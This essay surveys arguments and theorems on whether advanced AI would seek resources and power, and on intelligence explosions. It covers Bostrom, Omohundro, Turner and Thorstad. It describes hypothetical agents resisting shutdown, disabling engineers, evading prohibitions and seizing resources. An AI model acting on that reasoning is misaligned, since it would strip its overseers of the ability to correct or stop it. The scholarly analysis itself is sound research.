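# Whether Advanced AI Would Predictably Seek Resources, and Whether Its Growth Would Leave Human Intelligence Far Behind

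## The two claims and how they support each other

Much of the worry about superintelligent AI rests on two claims. One is that a capable artificial agent will try to acquire resources and control, whatever its ultimate goals, so people can predict this behaviour without knowing those goals. The other is that machine intelligence, once it improves itself, could grow until human intelligence is insignificant by comparison. Either claim could be true without the other, but each makes the other more worrying.

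A standard illustration of the first claim, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is a machine whose only aim is to calculate the decimals of pi. Having an aim here means only that the machine picks the actions it predicts will produce more digits. The decimals never end, and each further digit takes processor time, memory and electricity. More computers would let the machine calculate more digits, and being switched off would stop it calculating any. So even this harmless-looking aim gives the machine a reason to acquire computers, keep them running, and deal with anyone likely to take them away, although computers are not part of the aim itself. Much the same reasoning applies to a machine whose aim is to make paperclips.

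### Where the ideas come from

The second claim is older. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now means rapid growth in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive before 2000. That forecast was wrong, but his argument does not depend on the date.

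In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the end of the human era shortly after. Good had written that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, but he did not pursue that condition. Vinge doubted that the machine would be so docile, and thought it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

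The first claim concerns whether the machine would be docile. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers counteract the tendency. Bostrom's 2012 paper split the argument into two theses, one about which goals an intelligent machine could have and one about what it would do to achieve them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) combined the two and concluded, as quoted in Dmitri Gallow's draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, that the "default outcome" of creating machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a comparably permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini treat power-seeking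 as one of the two influential arguments.

### Goals, and the intelligence that serves them

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. For the pi machine, computing digits is the final goal and acquiring computers is an instrumental one. The machine is an extreme case, since its final goal never changes and overrides everything else. The blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) points out that Bostrom supposes only that a superintelligent AI *could* have final goals this stable and overwhelming.

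Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. An agent doesn't need a separate urge to pursue these goals. The article *Instrumental convergence* on the forum site GreaterWrong compares them to plane tickets. Nearly everyone on a plane has bought a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere, not because they had a drive to buy tickets. An engineer who searched the pi machine for a desire for computers might therefore find no separate desire to remove.

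Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses it to answer the objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world's computers would be too clever to care only about pi. He pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at nearly every point. There are a few exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

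Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Someone can have this skill and still be irrational in other ways. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who cares about his future pain, except for any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought the man irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner, for instance by scheduling all his dental surgery for Tuesdays. Bostrom makes a similar point about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could excel at planning and lack the faculty needed to grasp them. In a sense the definition settles the matter in Bostrom's favor, because a thesis about planning skill leaves open whether a *wise* machine could care only about pi. But planning skill is what makes a machine effective, so it is the right notion to use when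 predicting what the machine will do.

The thesis concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom says explicitly that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), by contrast, rejects the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. On this view, a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paperclips is highly unrealistic.

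The fact that evolution produced intelligence and values together does not refute the thesis, which is a claim about possible minds, because another process might still produce them separately. It is a better objection to a stronger assumption that people sometimes add to the thesis, that the goals of real AI systems will be spread widely across the range of possible goals. If training ties intelligence to particular values, as evolution did, the likely goals could occupy a small part of that range. Whether that would be reassuring depends on which goals they are, since the values that evolution instilled include a strong attachment to survival.

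### How the agent chooses

In many of the arguments about such agents, and most of the mathematics, the agent is an expected-utility maximiser. It scores each possible outcome of an act, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the act with the highest total. Suppose the pi machine scores one point for every trillion digits. If it stays on its own computer, it will certainly compute one trillion, for a total of 1. If it tries to get a larger cluster, it has an 80% chance of computing three trillion digits and a 20% chance that its operators notice and shut it down before it computes any. The total for trying is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4, so it tries. If the chance of success were only 30%, the total for trying would be 0.9, and the machine would stay on its own computer even though the cluster would be just as useful.

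Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, stresses that expected-utility maximisation is an assumption about how an agent pursues its goals, since an agent can maximise expected utility under any ranking of outcomes. It is still a substantial assumption. In *AGI-08 Talk*, a transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro defended it by arguing that agents that violate it waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will waste fuel driving in circles, and a system able to rewrite itself would want to remove such flaws. Tarsney adopts the assumption but is sceptical of arguments of this kind. Bostrom likewise notes that an agent with incoherent beliefs about probabilities, a related flaw, loses little by keeping them if it never expects to meet a bookmaker shrewd enough to exploit them.

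### How the claims connect

More intelligence helps with almost any goal, whether that is computing digits, making paperclips or curing patients. Self-improvement is therefore a convergent instrumental goal, like survival and acquiring resources. Omohundro argues that an improvement to a system's own algorithms benefits it for the rest of its existence. If that is right, the first claim supports the second, because a capable system would have its own reason to start and sustain an intelligence explosion. It would also have reason to acquire the computers needed for that growth.

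This support has limits. A motive to improve does not prove that improvement is possible, or that each step makes the next one easier. Some agents may also lack the motive. Bostrom allows that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and that the drawbacks of intelligence can outweigh its benefits. Another convergent goal, preserving one's current goals, can even discourage self-improvement. An agent that wants to compute digits of pi has reason to keep that goal, since a successor with different goals would compute fewer. Omohundro therefore expects systems to deliberate very carefully before they modify themselves, and a system that could not verify its successor's goals might decide not to create one. However, an intelligence explosion does not need a self-interested machine to start it. Vinge thought that economic and military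 competition among humans would be enough.

The second claim also supports the first. Power, in this debate, is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. In most real choices an agent gains some abilities and gives up others, and Tarsney proves that no general method can both rank all such options by power and show which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to take. An agent that mostly wants protection against a few terrible outcomes values different kinds of power from one that wants a chance at a few excellent ones. This difficulty shrinks when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximiser would then be tempted to seek that power, unless it already expected to do very well without it or seeking it had very large drawbacks.

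An intelligence explosion is one way a system might come within reach of such power, but only if that system pulls far ahead of everything else. Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to reveal relatively little about agents in a crowded world like the present one, where even the most powerful cannot hope for total control and pursuing power is risky. Bostrom also concedes that an agent with rivals of similar strength may not find expansion worthwhile. For the first claim, then, how the growth is distributed matters as much as how fast it happens. A fast explosion that improved thousands of competing systems together would support the claim much less than a slower one that left a single system dominant.

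### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the end

Bostrom's definition of instrumental convergence infers that if something would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that resources would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent would pursue them. It adds a third claim that the argument for catastrophe needs, which is that the agent would pursue them so far that humans permanently lost control of their future. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would serve many of Thorstad's goals. It doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law. Someone can also pursue money by working for a monthly salary, without seeking dominion over humanity.

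An agent may not pursue something useful, either because it has other values or because it has a better option. In the GreaterWrong article's example, a $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Similarly, even a single-minded agent will seize resources only if seizing them beats the alternatives, such as buying them.

The pi machine example shows that the answers can differ once the machine has a second value. Suppose it loses 2 points for any attempt to seize somebody else's cluster, whether or not the attempt succeeds. At the original odds, the total for trying drops from 2.4 points to 0.4, less than the 1 point for staying put, so the machine leaves the cluster alone. But if it has a 1% chance of taking over every computer in the world, worth a thousand trillion digits, that chance alone is worth 10 points, and only a penalty of more than 9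 would hold the machine back. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for values like these, where an achievable amount of what the agent wants outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity, and asks why anyone should expect real systems to have them.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne offer nation-states as a counterexample. A state that seeks power need not obliterate its competitors, because it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. By the arithmetic above, modest weight is enough when the agent has only a modest amount to gain, but it may not be enough when the potential gain is very large and the agent's desire for more has no limit.

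### The main positions

On the first claim, Omohundro and Bostrom hold that almost any sufficiently capable agent would seek resources by default, and that this default is dangerous. Tarsney sees some truth in this but thinks it may predict little unless near-absolute power is in reach. Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but, on Tarsney's reading, doubts that power is one of them. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments, informal and mathematical, do not establish that agents would seek power to the point of catastrophe.

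On the second claim, Good and Vinge expected a runaway, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has since recast Good's argument as a question about how fast a mind's intelligence would grow if it used that intelligence to improve itself. Others expect growth to slow as improvements become harder to find or as computing power runs short. Still others accept that machines may become far more intelligent than people but doubt that intelligence alone would give them control over the world. Vinge, though confident, also described how the runaway might fail to happen. If nobody managed to automate the design work needed for further hardware progress, that progress would level off, leaving very powerful computers that never "wake up".

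## The case that almost any capable agent would seek resources

It is hard to predict what a superintelligence will do. To know exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue (GreaterWrong). Yudkowsky (2015) makes the general point in *Cognitive uncontainability* that people cannot make sharp predictions about what an agent can and can't do when they cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their own minds. It therefore seems odd to be confident that such an agent would gather resources.

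### Predicting the position without the moves

Outcomes can be easier to predict than the steps that lead to them. The essay *Belief in Intelligence* describes a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend is driving them to the airport. At each junction the visitor doesn't know which way the friend will turn, but is confident they will reach the airport. Similarly, a spectator who can't guess Garry Kasparov's next move can still expect him to win.

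In both cases the observer knows the goal. A superintelligence's goal may be unknown, and its skill alone would not reveal it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that two minds that are very good at predicting the world will make similar predictions, because there is only one world to predict, but two minds that are very good at steering it may steer it to different places. A prediction that covers both minds therefore has to be about something they would both do on the way to those places.

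In an example from GreaterWrong, explorers on a distant planet find giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. Even without knowing whether the structure made cars or computers, they would conclude that somebody built it, because moving materials and energy efficiently helps with a huge range of projects. The best way to bring energy to a diamond factory is probably also the best way to bring it to a paperclip factory, even though diamonds and paperclips have almost nothing in common.

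The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one about AI. The explorers reason backwards from something they have already found. They only need to believe that builders produce pipes and cables far more often than geology does, which could be true even if only one builder in a hundred used them. A forecast about an AI has to show that most agents would choose the strategy. GreaterWrong sets roughly that standard, counting a type of strategy as convergent if, for at least 90% of possible goals, the best plan an agent could find is of that type.

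Only a broad type of strategy is likely to pass. "Mine ore with pickaxes" would fail, since there is probably a better way to get ore. The only alternative to "Gather more resources at some point" is never to gather any more, and it is hard to think of many goals best served by that. People can judge a choice this simple even if they can't plan as well as the machine. Bostrom likewise claims to predict a superintelligence's instrumental goals but not its specific actions, since it might pursue those goals in ways no human would think of, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

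### Omohundro's derivation

Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. This definition applies whether engineers build the system from neural networks or theorem provers. His other premise, from physics, is that every computation and every physical action uses space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do work. An agent whose goal requires computing or acting therefore needs some of each, and can usually do better with more. Having more will rarely hurt, because the agent can leave the surplus unused.

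In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot that scores outcomes only by how many games of chess it wins against good players. More computing power would let it search further ahead, and money would buy chess books and tutors. It would want these things early, so that it could use them for longer and keep others from taking them first. Most resources are in space, so in the long run it would have a reason to explore space. The robot could trade for resources that someone else owns, but it could also cheat, steal or kill to get them. Nothing in its goal counts against those methods, so how people would fare depends on which option would win it the most games.

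The robot has the same reason as the pi machine to stay switched on. If it expects its engineer to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the engineer permanently. It also has reason to store its data in several places and to run many copies of itself, so that losing one copy matters less. Each copy would still usually try to survive, because it is more certain of its own commitment to chess than of the others'. The robot would resist an engineer who wanted it to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

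Efficiency matters to the robot because its resources are always limited. It can become more efficient by improving its algorithms and by moving resources to where they add the most. Suppose one more processor would add three wins a year if it worked on openings, while the least useful processor now working on endgames adds only one. Moving that processor to openings gains two wins a year. The robot should keep reassigning processors until an extra one would add the same number of wins wherever it was assigned.

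The same reasoning applies to self-improvement, in which the robot changes its whole design. To redesign itself without losing its goal, the robot needs an accurate model of itself and an explicit statement of that goal. Omohundro's original paper starts with self-improvement and reaches resources last, but the order matters little because the parts reinforce each other. The robot can use extra computers to search for a better design, which then lets it play more chess with each computer.

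Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent the worst of this behaviour with simple prohibitions. If they gave the robot a strong aversion to changing its own code, it could still build a second machine to do the computations it can't do itself, or add a new layer of software and modify only that. The ban removes one way of getting better at chess, but the robot still gains from finding another. GreaterWrong describes a similar failure. A system whose designers have given it a reason to keep its off-switch might do so but build successors without one.

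### Bostrom's version

Bostrom treats instrumental convergence as one of three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. If its designers can give it a stable goal of their choosing, people can predict that it will pursue that goal. If somebody makes it by copying a human brain in fine detail, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Instrumental convergence is the third way, and it works better for more intelligent agents because they are more likely to notice what would serve their goals.

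The third method is most useful when the first two fail. Someone who knows an agent's actual goal should use that knowledge, even where most other goals would lead to different behaviour. In an example from GreaterWrong, you won't cut down a particular oak tree for wood if it is precious to you, even though most of the preferences you might have had would favour doing so.

Bostrom's list has five convergent goals, and he gives circumstances in which the reason for each one weakens.

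| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can keep working towards its final goal | A copy would do the work just as well |
| Keeping the same final goals | The agent's later self will still pursue them | Others will only deal with an agent that changes its goals, or storing the goals costs too much |
| Greater intelligence | The agent makes better decisions | The agent can rely on expert advice, or the extra thinking costs more than it gains |
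| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same inputs | Developing the technology costs more than it would bring |
| More resources | The agent can build and compute more | The agent cannot gather or use them cheaply, or rivals already hold them |

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the second item, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

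Bostrom argues that a superintelligence could have uses for far more than the computers needed to run its own mind. People often accumulate wealth far beyond their needs, in large part for social reasons such as gaining status, friends or influence, which a superintelligence might not share. But in his view, the value of resources depends on what the available technology can do with them. With mature technology, an agent could turn almost any matter and energy into faster computers, backup systems or defences, and such projects could use up far more than one planet.

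Technology would also make resources much easier to collect. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that repairs and copies itself using material it finds on the way. If an agent could launch a working probe, the probe's descendants could gradually settle much of the observable universe, assuming nobody else lived there, and the agent would only have to build the first one. With so little effort required, even slightly useful resources would be worth collecting. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to compute better plans for the planet and to defend it.

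Bostrom limits this conclusion to what he calls a singleton, here a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can decide policy for the whole world. He also assumes that the singleton can easily gather resources and convert them into something useful. An agent without that technology may find that expansion isn't worth the effort, and a latecomer may find that others have taken everything within reach. An agent that suspects there are other superintelligences faces strategic considerations that, Bostrom says, nobody fully understands. For instance, it might think that another superintelligence is simulating its world, and adjust its behaviour accordingly.

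Bostrom therefore predicts unlimited expansion for an agent that has already overcome its rivals or never had any. Omohundro's chess robot has a motive to break into computers long before it reaches that position. Whether it acts on the motive depends on its chance of getting caught and on what else it could do with its time. The physical premise about space, time, matter and energy doesn't determine either of these.

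### Modest goals with no stopping point

Computing pi never ends, but Bostrom argues that a goal that looks finished can also leave an agent with more to do. His example is an expected-utility maximiser whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its expected score equals its probability of success. Once it has made the paperclips, it is 99% sure that it counted correctly and that every clip meets the specification. Checking them and fixing any mistake raises the probability to 99.9%, and another round raises it to 99.99%. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If checking sacrifices nothing the agent cares about, and no other action would raise its score more, it keeps checking and keeps acquiring whatever equipment makes the checks more reliable.

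An agent that wants its paperclips to exist next year also has a reason to seek resources, because it has a reason to guard them and to protect the power supply of whatever guards them. Replacing the goal in the world with a number inside the machine doesn't remove this incentive. Omohundro notes that a chess robot built to maximise the register that records its wins could ignore chess and increase the number directly. But a larger number eventually needs more memory, and somebody could still reset the register, so this robot also has a use for hardware and protection.

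The paperclip agent would stop checking if each round carried even a small penalty. With a penalty of 0.001 per round, it would do the first round, which gains 0.009, and skip the second, which would gain only 0.0009. After making the paperclips, the agent can gain at most another 0.01 by any plan, including taking over the world. A penalty of 0.02 for seizing somebody else's property would therefore outweigh any benefit to the paperclip agent, though the pi machine's possible gains have no such limit.

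This is why GreaterWrong's main exception is an agent that can satisfy its goals in a limited region, over a limited time and with limited effort, and that also treats its own impact on the world as undesirable. Such an agent would probably take only what its task requires. Without the aversion to impact, it may keep checking forever that it has met its goals. If its goals are unlimited, the possible gains may outweigh the aversion.

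Impatience is a weaker restraint than it seems. Suppose the value an agent places on anything halves with each century it has to wait. The resources gained by a probe launched ten centuries from now would be worth only about a thousandth as much to the agent today, but so would the resources used to launch it. Bostrom points out that if the launch would be worthwhile when the time came, it is still worthwhile in today's terms. Strong impatience can still prevent expansion by making the agent unwilling to use resources now to develop probes that will be useful only much later.

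### Goals that escape

A goal with a real deadline is different, because resources that arrive after the deadline can't help achieve it. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no reason to improve its mind, develop new technology or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

Suppose the agent fetching milk scores 1 for instant delivery and loses 0.01 for every minute you wait, until the score reaches zero after 100 minutes. Walking to the shop and back takes 20 minutes and scores 0.8. Spending a day designing a faster vehicle scores nothing. But if taking a neighbour's unlocked car cuts the trip to 10 minutes, the score is 0.9, so the agent takes the car. It would also resist anyone who tried to switch it off on the way. The deadline stops the agent from accumulating resources,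 but not from grabbing something useful within reach. After 100 minutes, nothing it does can change its score, so it has no reason to check that the milk arrived. Without that cutoff, a small doubt about the delivery could lead it to keep checking, as in the paperclip example.

Other goals are exceptions because they concern resources directly. LessWrong's wiki page *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. Goals about the agent's own conduct can also be exceptions, depending on how its designers frame them. An agent that wants there to be as many honest answers in the world as possible could use unlimited computers to produce them, but an agent whose only goal is to answer the present question honestly could not. Omohundro's point about workarounds has little force against the second agent, because it has no further goal that a workaround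 would serve. The point applies much more strongly to a pi machine with a rule against stealing, which would still gain from getting someone else to steal for it.

The argument's supporters regard such goals as rare. GreaterWrong argues that if possible utility functions were written out in some simple formal language, most would not combine a limited goal with a cost for impact. Engineers would have to add both deliberately, and if they failed, the agent would still seek resources. Because this is a claim about proportions, mathematical versions of the argument have to define exactly how goals are counted. But developers do not pick goals at random from a list, and many of the jobs people want done are more like fetching milk than computing pi. GreaterWrong accepts that developers might try to build agents with limited goals and might succeed. For any particular system, then, the count matters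 less than Bostrom's first method, which depends on whether the designers can give the system the goal they intended.

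## What the theorems about power-seeking prove

Several researchers have stated the argument for resource-seeking mathematically. Their theorems make its assumptions explicit, including how to count goals when claiming that "most" of them favour gathering resources. The theorems cannot show that these assumptions hold for real AI systems.

### Regions the agent does not care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents one of the earliest models, which does not involve counting goals. The model divides a universe into regions, and at each step an agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources or produce new ones. A resource is anything that makes more actions available, such as energy, raw material or a piece of technology. The agent knows exactly what every action will do. It scores each plan by adding up the scores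 of the regions' final states, and it picks the plan with the highest total.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it gives back everything the agent puts into a region and at some point yields more. Building solar panels is an example, because the panels eventually produce more energy than it took to make them. Suppose the state of a region doesn't affect the agent's score. If the agent can have a cheap lunch there without disturbing its best plan for the other regions, at least one optimal plan includes the lunch. If the extra resources would also let the agent score higher elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. An agent that cares somewhat about the region will still take them if the gain elsewhere is bigger than the most it could lose there.

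"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" gives the example of a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1, and it scores a point for every 1 in the regions it cares about. Suppose it cares about only one region, which contains three 0s. Using only that region, it can burn one bit and use the energy to flip another, for a total of 1 point. If a neighbouring region that it doesn't care about has three more bits, it can burn those and flip all three of its own, for 3 points. The neighbouring region is worth 2 points to it. If it also valued leaving the neighbouring bits untouched, it would still burn them if that value were 1.5 points, but not if it were 2.5.

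This argument is meant to answer people who expect a superintelligence to ignore humanity because there is so much energy beyond Earth. An agent that can collect energy both on Earth and elsewhere has no reason to stop at the richer source. To show that it would spare the Earth, one would have to show that it would lose more than it gained by stripping the planet. The gain would include sunlight, of which each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules a day.

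The theorems prove less than this application requires. They guarantee that the agent takes something from the region, but that might not be enough to harm anyone who lives there. In the model, the agent also foresees everything and is outside the universe it acts on. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that this makes survival and self-improvement awkward to model.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the results mostly restate the familiar fact that agents make trade-offs. An agent with no concern for people would unsurprisingly treat them badly. In the bit universe, how much the agent cares about each region is an input, and designers could make it care a great deal about the region where people live. By the same theorems, it would then move resources into that region.

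However, an agent can care about a region without caring about what its inhabitants want. In the bit universe, an agent that cares about a region still rearranges it until almost every bit is either a 1 or burnt. Inhabitants who liked some of their 0s would lose them. To be safe, they would need an agent that scored the region roughly as they do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think human preferences are too complicated for that to happen by accident, but this is a separate premise that their theorems don't establish.

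### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give "most goals" an exact meaning. They use a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which trains systems through numerical rewards. At each step the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's action determines the probability of each possible next state. Every state carries a reward, and a reward t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, a reward of 8 that is three steps away is worth 1 now. If γ is 0.99, it is worth almost 7.8, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible discounted total.

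They define the power of a state as the agent's ability to achieve a range of goals from there. To calculate it, draw a reward for every state at random and work out the best total the agent could earn starting from state s. Then subtract the reward for s itself, since the agent is already there, and average the result over many draws:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward in s and V(s) is the highest discounted total reward from s onwards. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay where it is for good or move to one other state and stay there, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

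To define "most" reward functions, Turner and colleagues take a set of rewards and list every way to arrange them among the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for any set of rewards, at least as many of these arrangements support the claim as contradict it.

One theorem concerns an agent choosing between going left and going right. Suppose that everything it could do after going left has an exact counterpart after going right, and that going right also offers something extra. Swapping the rewards of the matching states turns each arrangement of rewards that favours left into a distinct one that favours right, so right is optimal under at least as many arrangements. This holds for any discount rate, but few environments match so exactly. A second theorem needs less exact matching but applies only to a perfectly patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average reward.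 Such an agent tends to end up in whichever part of the world has more places to settle.

Suppose an agent can settle in one of four end states, shutdown or one of three rooms, with rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 0. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of them and a room gets it in the other 18, so a room is a patient agent's best end state in 75% of cases. The same is true if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, since each state is equally likely to get the highest. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%. But if the agent has to go through a corridor to reach the rooms and cares only about its next step, it compares only shutdown with the corridor, and shutdown is better half the time.

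Shutdown is special because a robot can't leave it, not because it is unpleasant. A perfectly patient robot also tends not to stay forever at any particular spot on the floor, but it can pass through that spot on its way somewhere else.

More power also doesn't always make a route more attractive. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one road leads to three places where the agent could settle, while another leads more directly to only two of them. The road to all three gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But the agent takes it only if it likes the extra place best, which happens a third of the time, because the other road reaches the other two places sooner.

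Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but their proofs are about keeping options open, which can be harmless. For example, a robot crossing a room that contains a vase tends not to smash it straight away, because smashing it would leave the robot with fewer options. They also say that nobody yet understands formally when seeking power takes power away from other agents. Their theorems assume that the agent sees the whole state of the world and acts optimally, while real systems see only part of it and rarely act optimally.

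### Imperfect agents and trained agents

The assumption of optimality is unnecessary. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces it with retargetability, which means roughly that changing an agent's settings can redirect it from one outcome to another. In the paper's example, a game of Pac-Man ends when he dies to a ghost, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If some settings send him to the ghost, swapping the ghost's value with either the cherry's or the apple's gives settings under which he survives. As long as these swaps never produce the same settings twice, at least twice as many settings lead to survival as to death. With n such swaps, the ratio is at least n to 1.

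The result applies even to crude agents, such as one that reads a number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. It doesn't apply to an agent that goes to the ghost whatever its settings are. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because a general-purpose system is one that people can direct at many tasks.

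Training is supposed to pick out good settings, so Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that training leaves open. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. Getting the coin and reaching the end required the same behaviour, so both goals belong to the set. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and ran to the end.

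Krakovna and Kramar then put a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can choose to shut down. The rewards of states it never visited had no effect on its training, so swapping those rewards gives another goal compatible with that training. In their model the agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If a sufficiently patient agent still does best by shutting down, shutdown must have a higher reward than any of those states. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of one such state makes avoiding shutdown the better choice. With n of these states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, ignoring ties. That is three-quarters for three states and 99% for 99 states.

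The result shows that perfect behaviour in training doesn't by itself rule out resistance to shutdown later. To get the fraction, though, Krakovna and Kramar need several simplifying assumptions, which they list:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Training selects that goal at random from the compatible set.
- There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative.
- The agent is patient.
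- The agent cannot get from the new situation to any state it visited in training.

The theorem also assumes that shutdown is new to the agent, so it doesn't apply if the developer rehearses shutdown during training. The most doubtful assumption is random selection. When the coin moved, the CoinRun agent went wrong by extending something it had learned. If training had left its goals for unseen levels to chance, it might just as easily have run to an arbitrary spot in the middle.

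### Dreamland

Thorstad tests the counting argument by changing what happens at shutdown. Instead of entering a single state, the agent enters Dreamland, a network of harmless internal states akin to counting sheep. It can move freely between these states but can never leave. Suppose that a nine-state Dreamland replaces the shutdown state in the earlier example, which also had three rooms. The agent now has twelve places to settle, and the highest reward falls in Dreamland nine times in twelve. A patient agent therefore enters Dreamland three times in four, as often as it avoided shutdown before.

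Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive choices. If they accept that agents would go to Dreamland, the danger can easily be removed by telling agents about Dreamland. If they reply that no sophisticated agent would care which sheep it was counting, they can no longer infer what an agent will do from the number of states available to it, which was their reason for expecting it to avoid shutdown.

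The best reply is that deciding what counts as a separate state is part of building a model, and that a good model separates states only if their value would differ under plausible goals. All nine sheep-counting states are equally useless to a machine that wants digits of pi, so they should share one reward, and the chance that Dreamland is best falls back to one in four. But the difference between having ten computers and having a million matters for many goals.

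This seems a sensible way to build a model, and it restores the conclusion about shutdown. But the conclusion then depends on a judgement about what AI systems are likely to want, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such judgement.

### Values an agent could have had

An agent acts on the values it has, and Thorstad argues that we can learn little about what it will do by rearranging those values. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, valued at 1, and robbing her, valued at −100. Swapping the numbers gives the values of somebody who likes robbing old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, three-quarters of the arrangements give the highest value to a crime, but the extra options don't make Thorstad any more likely to commit one. Similarly, a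 superintelligent system trained on imperfect data might still reliably learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even if there were thousands of ways to disempower humanity.

Turner and colleagues accept part of this. They note that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers try to choose good ones but may find them hard to specify. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can also be read as a claim about a training process, with the rearranged values belonging to other agents the same process could have produced. This reading makes it easier to see why the rearrangements might matter, but developers don't choose the settings of a training process at random either.

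Krakovna and Kramar give a stronger answer because they rearrange only what training left open. An agent with the rearranged goal would have behaved identically in training, so its developers could not have spotted the difference by watching it. In Thorstad's example, this is like never having seen how Thorstad behaves around old ladies. The rearranged goal therefore fits the training record, but this doesn't show that it is as likely as the original. A trained system may extend what it has learned to new cases, as most people do when they form firm views about crimes they have never had the chance to commit.

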